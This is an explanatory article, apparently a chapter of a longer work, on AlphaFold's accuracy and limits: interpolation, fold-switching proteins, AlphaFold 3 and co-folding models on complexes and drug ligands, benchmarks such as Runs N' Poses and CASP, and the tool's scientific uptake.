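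### Would an unseen fold answer the charge of interpolation?

Whether AlphaFold is only interpolating depends on what it is supposed to be interpolating between. If critics mean that it can only adjust or blend whole folds from its training data, the retraining experiments are strong evidence against them. A network trained on one architecture had very little to blend, but it still predicted others about as well as the first AlphaFold had predicted its contest targets.

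Critics could instead mean that AlphaFold joins short, familiar pieces. Correctly predicting a new fold would not refute this, because new folds contain the same helices, strands and turns as old ones. Only the networks trained on a single class test this claim well. They tended to get the path of the chain roughly right and the unfamiliar pieces wrong, as one would expect if the alignment supplied the path and the training supplied the pieces. Relying on familiar pieces may limit what AlphaFold can predict, but it doesn't make its results any less new, just as a molecule can be a new discovery although it consists of known atoms.

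"Interpolation" is also a slightly misleading word because the alignment gives AlphaFold rough and incomplete information about the distances between parts of the new protein. The network has learned to turn this information into a structure, much as a surveyor who has only mapped Scottish islands could map a Pacific island from a table of distances between its landmarks. The new map would not be an interpolation between the old ones, but the surveyor could not draw it without the table.

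A harder test would require AlphaFold to predict, blind and with high confidence, the structures of a series of proteins that had both new folds and no detectable relatives. These could be designed proteins. The team covered by Drug Target Review worked out which folds with sheets of four to eight strands should be possible but had never been observed, then designed proteins to test those predictions. For a test of AlphaFold, the designers would have to choose the candidates without its help. If AlphaFold passed, critics could still say that the new proteins obey the same chemistry as the ones it trained on, but every successful prediction in physics also relies on new cases obeying the same laws as old ones.

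## How does it handle proteins that change shape?

AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one structure for a protein that has several. It handles modest movements fairly well, but it misses the second fold of most proteins that have two, and its confidence scores are a poor guide to which predictions are right. Researchers can get more shapes by altering its input, though they disagree about whether the network infers these shapes or reproduces them from its training data.

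### Proteins with more than one structure

Anfinsen's principle that the sequence determines the structure is only approximately true, because many proteins have to move to do their work. The human transport protein MCT1 sits in the cell membrane, and its two halves tilt against each other, opening it first to one side and then to the other. Each half keeps its own shape. Smaller changes can also matter. Plasmepsin II, a protein of the malaria parasite, has a pocket that interests drug designers because it is closed in the protein's usual structure but can open to hold a small molecule.

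Fold-switching proteins change shape much more. KaiB, part of the daily clock of cyanobacteria, has 108 residues, and about 40 of them rearrange when it switches between a day fold and a night fold. In their January 2026 review, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Myeongsang Lee and Lauren Porter estimate that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds.

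Disordered regions have no fixed structure. Some are just spacers between working parts, while others have functions of their own, such as helping proteins gather into droplets inside the cell. AlphaFold 2 normally gives these regions a low pLDDT, but a low score can mean several things. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) distinguishes "near-predictive" stretches, which can be almost right despite the score, from "pseudostructure", which has misleading scraps of helix or sheet, and "barbed wire", wide loops with no predictive value. Some disordered regions also get high scores. Lee and Porter cite a study in which AlphaFold 2 confidently predicted neat coils of sheet for some repetitive sequences that are disordered.

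Biologists call the full set of a protein's shapes, with the share of time it spends in each, an ensemble. At equilibrium the share of shape $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-G_i/RT}}{\sum_j e^{-G_j/RT}}$$

where $G_i$ is the free energy of the shape, $T$ is the temperature and $R$ is a constant. At room temperature $RT$ is about 0.6 kcal/mol. In KaiB from one bacterium, NMR measurements by Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*, showed 89% of the molecules in the day fold and 11% in the night fold. That corresponds to an energy difference of only 0.6 × ln(89/11), or about 1.2 kcal/mol. Three mutations were enough to change the shares to 14% and 86%. To predict an ensemble, a program therefore has to find all the important shapes and also estimate their energies very precisely.

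### Why the network gives one answer

Crystallography tends to capture the shape that is most stable under the conditions that made the protein crystallize. The PDB therefore has only one shape for most proteins.

The training loss also favours a single prediction. Suppose that 80% of a protein's training structures have a domain in position A, and 20% have it in position B, 10 Å away. FAPE, AlphaFold 2's main loss, grows in proportion to the distance from the true position, up to a cap of 10 Å. The average loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 Å if the network always predicts A, 8 Å if it always predicts B, and 5 Å if it always predicts the point halfway between them, so it does best by always predicting A. The real loss compares many residues at once, but it also favours the more common shape.

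Training also discourages varied predictions. The network receives a different random part of a protein's alignment each time, while the correct structure stays the same. *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles* (2025) points out that the loss therefore penalises predictions that change depending on which relatives the alignment contains. With a fixed alignment, AlphaFold 2 returns nearly the same structure on every run.

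Hinge motions are easier to predict than fold switches because most of the contacts between residues stay the same. Lee and Porter describe an experiment by Bryant and Noé, who retrained the AlphaFold 2 architecture on a version of the PDB without the alternative shapes. The network, CFold, predicted 57% of the withheld shapes correctly. It succeeded on small and moderate changes, including many hinge motions, but failed on fold-switching proteins, whose two folds have very different contacts. The architecture can therefore predict some movements that it never trained on.

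### A test on 99 proteins

In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 proteins that each have two known folds. All 92 pairs were in OpenFold's training set, so AlphaFold 2 had probably trained on them too. The team counted a success only if a method produced both folds, with a TM-score above 0.6 in the part of the protein that switches.

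| Method | Proteins with both folds predicted, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard single-chain version | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3, with binding partners where possible | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF, which masks parts of the alignment | 7 |
| AF-Cluster, which splits the alignment into groups | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

The combined success rate was 35%, from more than 280,000 predicted structures. A lack of evidence in the alignments explains only some of the failures. Earlier work had found coevolution specific to each of the two folds in 56 of the proteins, but AlphaFold 2 missed fold switching in 35 of them.

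Filtering by confidence score made AF-Cluster's results worse. Overall, 30% of its structures matched neither known fold, but among those with the highest confidence scores the figure was nearly 70%. AF-Cluster had found the less common fold of 18 proteins, but only seven of these remained when the team kept just the high-scoring predictions, which biologists are usually advised to trust.

Chakravarty and colleagues also repeated Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking test, this time giving AlphaFold 2 both real folds of each of 76 proteins. It ranked the more stable fold higher half the time, no better than chance. In the original test, the network had to separate good structures from flawed ones. Here both candidates were well-formed proteins, so a score for how well neighbouring parts fit together would have done little to distinguish them.

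The team then generated about 280,000 more structures for seven proteins outside the training data, and AlphaFold correctly predicted the alternative fold of one. Five of the seven were distant relatives of the bacterial protein RfaH, and the one it got right was the most similar to RfaH. AF-Cluster found both folds for four of the five, but with low confidence, and it wrongly gave a second fold to two relatives that do not switch. The other two proteins were Sa1, a designed protein that changes fold with temperature, and human BCCIPα, which is not known to switch and was included to test an unfamiliar fold. Seven proteins are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result gives little reason to expect AlphaFold to do better on new fold switchers than on old ones.

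### Did it memorise RfaH?

RfaH is a protein that helps control which genes a bacterium uses. When RfaH is inactive, the domain at the end of its chain is a bundle of helices packed against the rest of the protein. When RfaH binds to the machinery that copies DNA into RNA, this domain comes loose and refolds into sheets.

Chakravarty and colleagues followed the prediction through AlphaFold 2's recycling, in which the network feeds its output back in as input. The program predicted sheets for the tail on the first pass, when the structure depends only on the alignment, and the tail became more helical with each further pass. Because the program also draws a new sample of the alignment for every pass, the team ran each sample separately through a single pass, and every one gave sheets. The helices evidently came from something other than the evolutionary evidence, which pointed to sheets.

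Next, the team gave AlphaFold 2 only the tail's own sequence, without any related sequences. All 25 predicted structures were helical bundles, although the isolated tail folds into sheets in the laboratory. The team concluded that the program had memorised the helical structure during training and associated it with the sequence.

The recycling result is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Helices are correct for the whole protein when it is idle, and a network with a good scoring function might have reached them because they pack well against the rest of RfaH. That can't explain the helices predicted for the isolated tail, but the tail's sequence may favour helices locally. Lee and Porter report that CFold also predicts a helical bundle from the tail's sequence alone, even though it had not trained on RfaH's alternative fold.

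BCCIPα is a more convincing case of misplaced association. Its sequence is 80% identical to that of BCCIPβ, whose structure was probably in the training data, but the two have completely different folds. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 both predicted BCCIPβ's fold for BCCIPα, even when the input included the protein that BCCIPα binds in the experimental structure.

### The dispute over altered alignments

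AF-Cluster began when Wayment-Steele and colleagues noticed that AlphaFold 2 predicted the night fold for a KaiB that is more stable in its day fold. When they kept only the 50 closest relatives in the alignment, it predicted the day fold, but with the closest 100 it predicted the night fold again. They reasoned that the alignment contained evidence for both folds, and that the evidence for one outweighed the evidence for the other. AF-Cluster therefore sorts the alignment into groups of similar sequences and runs AlphaFold 2 on each group separately. For KaiB, this produced both folds with high confidence.

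The team also tested new predictions in the laboratory. AF-Cluster predicted that a little-studied KaiB variant would prefer the night fold, and NMR confirmed it, with a structure about 1.9 Å from the prediction. The researchers chose the three mutations that reversed KaiB's preference by comparing the groups that gave different folds, picking out the residues that differed most, and using AlphaFold 2 to find a small set of changes that would flip its prediction.

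Porter's group objected to both the method and the explanation. In *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2* (2024), Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues reanalysed the published predictions for RfaH. The tail was accurate in 10 of 250 structures (4%) predicted from groups of similar sequences, and in 5 of 21 (24%) predicted from sequences picked at random. AF-Cluster also predicted a day fold for the newly tested KaiB variant, but the NMR experiments showed no sign of one. The group's own method, CF-random, which uses random samples, avoided that error but made a similar one on another KaiB variant.

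*ColabFold predicts alternative protein structures from single sequences, coevolution unnecessary for AF-cluster* reports that KaiB predictions from one sequence, without an alignment, were on average within 2.0 Å of AF-Cluster's. This suggests that AlphaFold 2 did not need coevolution to find the second fold. Schafer and colleagues added that JPred4, an older program that predicts only where a chain forms helices and sheets, reproduced all the experimentally confirmed KaiB predictions, including the effect of the three mutations.

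Wayment-Steele and colleagues replied in 2025 with a shuffling experiment, which Lee and Porter summarise. Shuffling each column of an alignment separately keeps the mix of amino acids at every position but destroys the links between positions. AlphaFold 2 had predicted a correct fold at least half the time for 12 of 345 groups of sequences from RfaH and Mad2, another fold-switching protein, which helps control cell division. After shuffling, it predicted a correct fold less often for those 12 groups. The researchers concluded that coevolution within the groups mattered.

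Lee and Porter answered that this "misses the point", because the question is whether AlphaFold needs to have trained on the second fold. They gave the same 12 groups to CFold, which had not trained on the second fold, and none of its 1,200 structures matched the experiments. CFold could still predict the usual folds of both proteins from full alignments, so it could use coevolution in general.

Both results could be right. The links between positions may help AlphaFold 2 settle on a fold it learned in training, without being enough to specify a new one. Shuffling is also an imperfect control because the shuffled relatives no longer match any real protein, which would hinder a network that works by recognising relatives. CFold might have failed partly because it was trained on less data. Other researchers still favour the coevolution account. In *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate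 Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that they can isolate subsets of sequences that encode different shapes.

Whatever the mechanism, the KaiB experiments involved real predictions about proteins that nobody had measured. Both folds were already in the PDB, so the discovery was which protein takes which fold. Porter's group has since deliberately used such associations. AlphaFold 2 predicts only one fold for Sa1 from a full alignment, but it predicts the other when the alignment contains just Sa1 and a relative with that fold. *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) reports that CF-random, which uses the same ability, finds more alternative shapes than other methods based on AlphaFold 2. The review describes all these methods as generators of candidate shapes, because they do not estimate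 how much time a protein spends in each.

### Ensembles at CASP

*Breaking the conformational ensemble barrier* reports that CASP first tested predictions of several shapes of the same molecule in 2022, and that groups had full or partial success on four of nine targets. In one case, groups correctly predicted a large change in shape caused by a single mutation.

The 2024 round had ten such targets, some of them RNA or complexes with DNA. According to *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16*, for five targets at least one group predicted both reference shapes reasonably well, with TM-scores above 0.75. But predictions got the details that distinguish the two shapes right for only one target, a barrel-shaped protein that closes around a small molecule, and a structure of its empty form was already available. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks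 for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, called the state of the art "still very poor".

In another 2024 challenge, groups had to predict the continuous range of arrangements taken by two protein domains joined by a flexible linker of six residues. They could submit up to 1,000 structures, with the share of time the protein spends in each. The organisers compared the 35 submissions with NMR data and with measurements of how the protein scatters X-rays in solution, and none came close to matching both. The submissions that best fitted the X-ray data did not rank highly on the NMR data. McBride, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the problem unsolved in *Predicting Pose Distribution of Protein Domains Connected by Flexible Linkers*.

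For its 2026 ensemble targets, CASP asked for proteins with a few well-determined shapes and for others whose range of shapes is constrained by several kinds of low-resolution data. The assessors were due to present their results at the Rome conference. Their full papers on the 2024 round took about a year to appear, so a detailed account of progress since that round will probably not appear until well after the conference.

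### Training on simulated motion

Simulations can supply shapes that the PDB lacks. Lewis, Hempel and colleagues at Microsoft published a model called BioEmu in *Science* in 2025. It uses AlphaFold 2's internal representation of a sequence to generate many structures, and is meant to produce each shape as often as the real protein adopts it. The team trained it on static structures, more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion, and laboratory measurements of protein stability, and reported errors in free energy of about 1 kcal/mol. That is impressive for such a fast method, but for the KaiB protein above, where the true share is 89%, an error of that size could put the predicted share anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

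Fold switching is especially difficult to learn this way. A switch usually takes seconds or longer to happen, which is more time than all of BioEmu's simulated motion combined. Special techniques speed up the simulations, but Lee and Porter write that these have so far explored the route between two known folds and never found a new fold. *ConforNets* (2026) notes that networks trained to learn whole energy landscapes often miss major shapes, which is why other researchers still look for those shapes by perturbing AlphaFold.

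BioEmu has a different objective from AlphaFold 2, but people chose that one too. They decided that the model should capture how often a protein takes each shape, selected the simulations and experiments it would learn from, and set the measure of error before training.

### Is this a limit of fixed objectives?

AlphaFold's failures on fold-switching proteins are better evidence of limits in its data and objective than of a limit in fixed objectives generally. AlphaFold 2's loss rewarded predicting one structure, but its designers could write a loss that rewards predicting several. Changing the prediction method is not enough, though. AlphaFold 3 builds structures by removing random noise, so it can return different shapes on different runs, yet it predicted both folds for fewer proteins than AlphaFold 2 did. The shortage of training examples looks like the more serious obstacle.

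A system that set its own goals could decide to look for second folds, but it would still need experiments or much longer simulations to learn what they are. Being able to run experiments would help it more than choosing its own goals.

One weakness of fixed objectives here is that somebody has to be able to specify them. For single structures, CASP had an accepted score and the PDB held known structures long before DeepMind started. For ensembles, two good kinds of measurement can rank the same predictions differently, and researchers are still working out what counts as a correct answer. AlphaFold 2 could not have detected this gap in its own objective, because its confidence scores were often higher for the wrong structures. Biologists found it because they already knew from experiments that these proteins had a second fold.

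## How does it handle complexes of several molecules?

AlphaFold 3 gets most pairs of proteins at least roughly right, but it is much less reliable with antibodies, drugs and nucleic acids (DNA and RNA). With drugs, its accuracy depends heavily on whether the PDB already held a similar complex, so the objection that it is interpolating from known structures is harder to answer here than for single proteins. Several groups have built programs with the same basic design as AlphaFold 3, and researchers call them all co-folding models because they predict the joint structure of several molecules at once.

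### Why complexes are harder

Coevolution can reveal contacts between two proteins as well as within one. If positions 3 and 7 in the earlier example belonged to different proteins, their matching changes would still suggest that they touch. But each row of the alignment would have to contain both proteins from the same species. Many species have several near-copies of a protein, so it is often unclear which copy goes with which partner. Wrong matches obscure the pattern, and leaving out the doubtful species leaves fewer sequences to compare. Complexes of identical chains don't have this matching problem, but two positions that change together may touch within one chain or between two.

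This evidence is almost entirely missing for antibodies. The immune system makes a new antibody within weeks by recombining and mutating pieces of genes, so the antibody and its target, the antigen, have no long history of evolving together. AlphaFold 2 is also less accurate for contacts between a pathogen's proteins and its host's, according to *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes*. A synthetic drug did not evolve, so an alignment can help a program find the protein's shape but contains no record of where the drug binds.

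The program also needs the number of copies of each chain in the complex as input. Abriata and Dal Peraro found that this information helped a good deal in the 2024 contest. In 2026 the organisers first released each complex without the copy numbers, then again with them.

### What AlphaFold-Multimer changed

Soon after DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, outside researchers found that it could often predict the structure of a pair of proteins if they entered the two chains as one. DeepMind released a version for complexes, AlphaFold-Multimer, in October 2021. It kept most of the architecture, but DeepMind trained it on whole complexes and matched sequences from the same species in its alignments.

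DeepMind also changed the training loss. If a complex contains two identical chains, the labels A and B are arbitrary, so the program tries the possible labellings and scores the one that fits best. The company also raised the cap on errors between chains from 10 Å to 30 Å. Under the old cap, a residue 15 Å out of place received the same penalty as one 25 Å out, so training did not reward moving a badly docked chain part of the way back. A new confidence score, ipTM, estimates how accurately the chains are positioned relative to one another.

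### How AlphaFold 3 works

DeepMind and its drug-development sister company, Isomorphic Labs, published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe a network that accepts nearly every kind of molecule in the PDB. The network divides molecules into tokens. A standard amino acid or a nucleotide, the building block of DNA and RNA, is one token. In a ligand, a small molecule that binds to a protein, each atom other than hydrogen is a token. The enzyme CDK2 has 298 amino acids and its ligand ATP has 31 such atoms, for a total of 329 tokens. The user enters the ligand as a line of text listing its atoms and bonds.

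Alignments matter less than in AlphaFold 2. A module of four blocks adds information from them to the pair table, and the network then discards the alignments. The Pairformer, which has 48 blocks, replaces the Evoformer. It keeps the triangle updates but works only on the pair table and on a second table with one list of numbers per token.

The largest change is in how the network places the atoms. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, a method already common in image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to the true positions $x$, and the network $D$ learns to recover them. In simplified form the loss is

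$$L = \left\| D(x + \sigma\varepsilon,\ \sigma,\ z) - x \right\|^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its size and $z$ stands for the two tables. With a lot of noise, the network has to work out the overall arrangement. With a little, it has to get bonds and angles right.

To make a prediction, the program starts with atoms at random positions and reduces the noise step by step. Going from noise level $\sigma$ to a lower level $\sigma'$, it moves each atom to

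$$x' = D + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,(x - D)$$

where $D$ is now the network's current estimate of that atom's position. If the noise falls from 10 to 8, the atom moves a fifth of the way towards the estimate. The network then makes a new estimate from the new positions.

Diffusion let DeepMind drop the rigid residue pieces and the penalties for impossible bonds, both of which would have been awkward to apply to arbitrary molecules. By default, AlphaFold 3 makes 25 structures, five from each of five random starting points called seeds, and returns the one with the best confidence score.

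During training, some of the network's abilities peaked early and then declined, probably because it had overfitted to a small number of examples, while others were still improving. DeepMind's staff responded by adjusting how often each kind of example appeared, and they picked the final version by a weighted average of scores they had chosen.

### Accuracy by type of complex

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published the clearest figures in *Performance and structural coverage of the latest, in-development AlphaFold model* (2023). DockQ, the measure for proteins, runs from 0 to 1. Assessors treat 0.23 as acceptable, 0.49 as medium and 0.80 as high quality.

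| Complex | Counts as correct | Earlier method | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and protein | DockQ above 0.23 | 68.9% (AlphaFold-Multimer) | 78.1% |
| Antibody and antigen | DockQ above 0.23 | 21.2% (AlphaFold-Multimer) | 51.5% |
| Protein and ligand | Ligand within 2 Å | 52.3% (Vina) | 73.6% |

Vina is a conventional docking program, which fits a ligand into a given protein structure. It had an unfair advantage because it started from the protein's experimental structure, in which the ligand's pocket already had the right shape. With structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, its success rate was only 13.1%.

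The ligand figures come from PoseBusters, a set of 428 complexes. The finished version of Abramson and colleagues' AlphaFold 3 scored 76%, according to *How have AlphaFold 3’s predictions been validated?*, a page from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts AlphaFold's database. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 scored 80.5% on a cleaned-up version of the set, or 93.2% when given the pocket's location. The model did worse on chains of sugars attached to proteins, placing 42.1% of them correctly. For RNA, it beat the best automatic AI entry from the 2022 contest but not the best entry that had help from human experts.

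The antibody result is impressive given how little evolutionary evidence there is, but it took a lot of computing. Abramson and colleagues found that the top-ranked antibody predictions kept improving as the number of seeds rose to 1,000, which was not generally true of other complexes. Sampling does not explain the whole gain over AlphaFold-Multimer, because they gave both programs 1,000 seeds.

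### Invented structure and wrong chirality

A diffusion model produces sharp local detail even where its prediction is uncertain, so AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts ordered structure in regions that have none. In a nuclear pore complex, the gateway into a cell's nucleus, it did this for some of the 1,854 residues that the experiment could not resolve. DeepMind reduced the problem by adding AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to the training data, because these show disordered regions as long, loose loops. The false structures usually have very low confidence scores, and EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* calls them quite rare.

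AlphaFold 3 also makes mistakes in chirality, or handedness. Many molecules have mirror-image forms that bind differently, and AlphaFold 3 gave the wrong form in 4.4% of PoseBusters cases, even though its input specified the right one and the ranking penalised mistakes. It sometimes puts atoms, or even entire chains, on top of one another. Most of the remaining overlaps occur in very large complexes of protein and nucleic acid.

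AlphaFold 3 also has trouble with proteins that change shape. Cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs bind, is open when empty and closed when it holds a drug. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases.

### Testing on unfamiliar drugs

PoseBusters contains only structures newer than the training data, but new structures often resemble old ones. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that shows how accuracy changes with similarity to the training data. It contains 2,600 high-quality protein–ligand complexes released after September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models tested (AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1).

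For each complex they searched the training data for the closest match and calculated

$$\text{similarity} = \text{pocket coverage} \times \text{SuCOS}$$

Pocket coverage is the share of the binding pocket that the two proteins have in common. SuCOS measures how much the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features once the pockets are lined up. If a training complex shares 90% of the pocket but its ligand overlaps by 40%, the similarity is 36 out of 100. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position and its distances to the surrounding protein were accurate.

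All four models did much better on familiar complexes. The success rates for each level of similarity are shown as curves, but other tests on the benchmark indicate the size of the drop. *Pearl* (2025), which presents a rival model, reports that AlphaFold 3 placed 74.4% of ligands across the whole benchmark within 2 Å in a physically possible way. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports 28.9%, or 26 of 90 ligands, for the least familiar group, with similarity below 20. The two tests did not use identical rules, but that cannot explain a gap this large.

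Škrinjar and colleagues checked several possible reasons why the models did worse on unfamiliar complexes. A docking program given the true protein structure did about equally well on these complexes, so they were not physically harder. The models usually found the right pocket but put the ligand in the wrong position inside it. In the familiar groups, a crude method that copied the ligand's position from the closest training complex came close to AlphaFold 3. This method isn't a practical rival, because it was given the training complex closest to the true answer, but it shows how much of AlphaFold 3's success simple copying could achieve.

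The benchmark also explains the high scores on PoseBusters, where 87% of the complexes have a similarity above 50. It is harder to reconcile with the results of another test, FoldBench, which EMBL-EBI describes. On that test, AlphaFold 3 succeeded with 64.9% of ligands overall, 69.0% when the protein was unfamiliar and 64.3% when the ligand was unfamiliar. But a protein counted as unfamiliar on FoldBench if its sequence was less than 40% identical to any in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues show that such a protein can still have almost the same pocket as one in the training data and hold a similar ligand in the same way, so their measure is better suited to detecting copying.

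The models did somewhat better on ligands that occur in many different proteins, such as ATP and related molecules, even when the complex was unfamiliar. This suggests that they can learn something general about a molecule after training on it in enough binding pockets, and that most drugs appear in too few for this.

### Do the predictions follow physics?

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by disrupting binding sites. They started with the protein CDK2 bound to ATP, a structure that was in the training data. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help hold it in place. They made three versions of the protein, each changing all the residues that touch ATP in a different way, and ran AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on each version.

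In the first version, every contact residue became glycine, which has almost no side chain to hold the ligand. All four models still placed ATP in much the same position. In the second version, the residues became phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket and push ATP out. Some models shifted the ligand, but none moved it clear of the site, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. Replacing each residue with a chemically dissimilar one also made little difference. Three of the four models gave similar results for MEK1, an enzyme whose complex was not in their training data.

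Masters and colleagues then repeated the three changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. Among its confident predictions, 78% had the ligand in the right place before any change, and 42% to 52% still did afterwards, depending on the type of change. If the models followed physics, these figures should have fallen close to zero.

The expected results came from chemical reasoning, not from measurements on the altered proteins, and a few of these proteins might still bind their ligands weakly. Almost every ligand in the models' training data was bound to something, and the models can indicate that a ligand does not bind only by reporting low confidence. But this would not explain why they so often placed the ligand in its original position. The alignment might, since a protein with eleven altered residues still has the same relatives as CDK2.

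The models' predictions did reflect some chemistry. When the team added methyl groups to a sugar one by one, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its binding pocket, while Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) also found mixed results when it examined the range of positions that Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, predicts for ligands in three newer complexes. In one, the model reached the correct position without drifting towards its training examples, but elsewhere it favoured positions that resembled them.

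### How far to trust the confidence scores

A model that often fails is still useful if it distinguishes good predictions from bad ones. Co-folding models do this poorly for ligands. Škrinjar and colleagues found that a model's top-ranked structure was usually not much better than one picked at random from the 25 it generated. *Pyrite* (2026) reports the same for three newer public models, though its developers were promoting their own system. Better ranking would not be enough, because even the best of the 25 structures got worse as complexes became less familiar.

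For protein complexes the scores rank predictions well, but people often misread them as probabilities. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, point out that an ipTM of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of being right. It could not, because the chance depends on the standard. Of 100 predictions with that score, perhaps 75 might be acceptable and 30 of high quality (invented numbers), and one score cannot equal both shares. They therefore used complexes with known structures to estimate

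$$g_t(s) = P(\text{DockQ} \ge t \mid s)$$

which is the probability that a prediction with score $s$ reaches quality $t$. On 1,257 antibody complexes that they had held back, these estimates closely matched the share of predictions that really passed.

When the conversion was fitted on general protein complexes and applied to 304 complexes from AlphaFold's database, it did worse than the raw score at the two lower standards. About 30 known structures of the new kind were enough to correct it. The corrected conversion helps a laboratory decide how many predictions to test, but it doesn't change the predictions, and the 30 structures have to come from experiments.

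### CASP and the newest systems

When CASP's organisers planned the 2026 round, they called immune complexes a "major failure area" for deep learning. They wrote that predictions for drug-like molecules often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially when little similar data existed. For nucleic acids, deep learning was usually no better than older approaches, and both failed badly without a related structure to copy. Abriata and Dal Peraro add that predictions in 2024 of how tightly a ligand binds were "totally unreliable", although AlphaFold 3 placed ligands better than many of the contest's entrants.

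Mao and Yang report that the Nankai–Tianjin team that won the single-protein category in 2026 also came first for immune complexes and for complexes overall. It was the best at predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contains, and its server ranked first among automatic entries for complexes of protein and nucleic acid. These rankings only compare entries with each other, so even the best team may still often fail on immune complexes.

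In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a drug design engine, IsoDDE, which it says more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses. If the company's figure for AlphaFold 3 was close to the 28.9% above, IsoDDE would succeed on more than half of that group. The company also reports that IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 on 334 antibody complexes. One of its examples, which AlphaFold 3 got wrong, is a drug-like molecule in a pocket that stays hidden until the molecule binds.

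### More data, more sampling or a new principle?

More data of the usual kind has not helped much with unfamiliar ligands. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than Boltz-1, and Škrinjar and colleagues found that this made more of the test complexes familiar but did not visibly improve results on the rest. They contrast this with AlphaFold 2, which could draw on billions of protein sequences as well as structures. No comparable data exists for drugs, and the OpenBind consortium hopes to fill part of the gap with new experiments. In August 2026 it released an open model and 717 new ligand-bound structures for testing predictions, as Colbert (2026) reports in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*.

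Sampling and selection account for much of the recent progress with proteins. AlphaFold 3 needs up to 1,000 seeds for antibodies, and the winning team in 2026 ran several prediction engines and chose among their results. For ligands, combining systems has so far mainly helped the weaker ones catch up with the stronger ones. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* tested an add-on called SoupFold on the 90 least familiar ligands. SoupFold raised the number of successes from 19 to 23 for Protenix, from 14 to 22 for OpenDDE, another public model, and from 25 to 26 for ESMFold2, a 2026 model. ESMFold2's 26 successes only equalled AlphaFold 3's result.

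The obstacle may instead be the models' design or training objective. *Boltz-1 as a force field* (2026) examines whether the way people build and train these models stops them from learning physical laws, whatever the data. If so, people would have to change the design or the objective. Wu and colleagues changed the objective when they improved AlphaFold 2's antibody predictions by training it further on their replacement for FAPE.

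IsoDDE could be evidence of a new principle, but Isomorphic Labs' announcement reports results without explaining how the system achieved them. Its antibody chart plots accuracy against the computing used for each prediction, so sampling probably contributes. The results on unfamiliar drugs may come from a better method or from training on structures that nobody else has. Only a better method would show that a model can predict complexes unlike those in its training data.

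## What have scientists found with it?

AlphaFold has helped biologists model the scaffold of one of the cell's largest protein complexes, identify a previously unknown protein partner in fertilisation, and interpret X-ray data they had been unable to solve for years. In each case the biologists chose the question, and experiments supplied part of the answer. Studies of whole fields show that researchers still determine about as many structures by experiment as they did before AlphaFold, often with its help. AlphaFold's effect on medicine has been small so far.

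### The database and its users

DeepMind and EMBL-EBI opened a free database of predictions in July 2021. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, report that it grew from 365,000 structures, including almost all human proteins, to more than 200 million a year later. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now lists over 260 million, which both companies and academics may use. In September 2026, the database added predictions for viruses, which it had previously left out for safety reasons. These additions also cover complexes. A search through the proteins of 2,812 viruses produced confident predictions for 5,279 pairs of different proteins and 2,749 pairs of identical ones.

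More than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2 by October 2024. DeepMind's own review, *AlphaFold: Five years of impact* (2025), reports that over three million researchers were using the database a year later, a third of them in low- and middle-income countries. These totals do not distinguish a student who looked up a protein once from a laboratory that relies on the predictions every week.

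The review also mentions more than 200,000 papers that incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. That figure matches the estimate of 218,000 that Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) reached in *AI in Science* by following chains of citations. They found nearly 41,000 papers that cite AlphaFold's core publications directly, 68% of them (about 28,000) for their methods. The other 190,000 or so cite papers that cite AlphaFold, and many of the scientists who wrote them may never have used it.

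DeepMind says that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research aims to understand disease. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson used the subject terms that medical librarians attach to papers, and classed only 9.4% of the papers directly linked to AlphaFold and 14.8% of the indirectly linked ones as disease research. The share for structural biology as a whole was about 24%. The two counts probably define disease research differently, but the lower one provides no evidence that AlphaFold's users are unusually focused on medicine.

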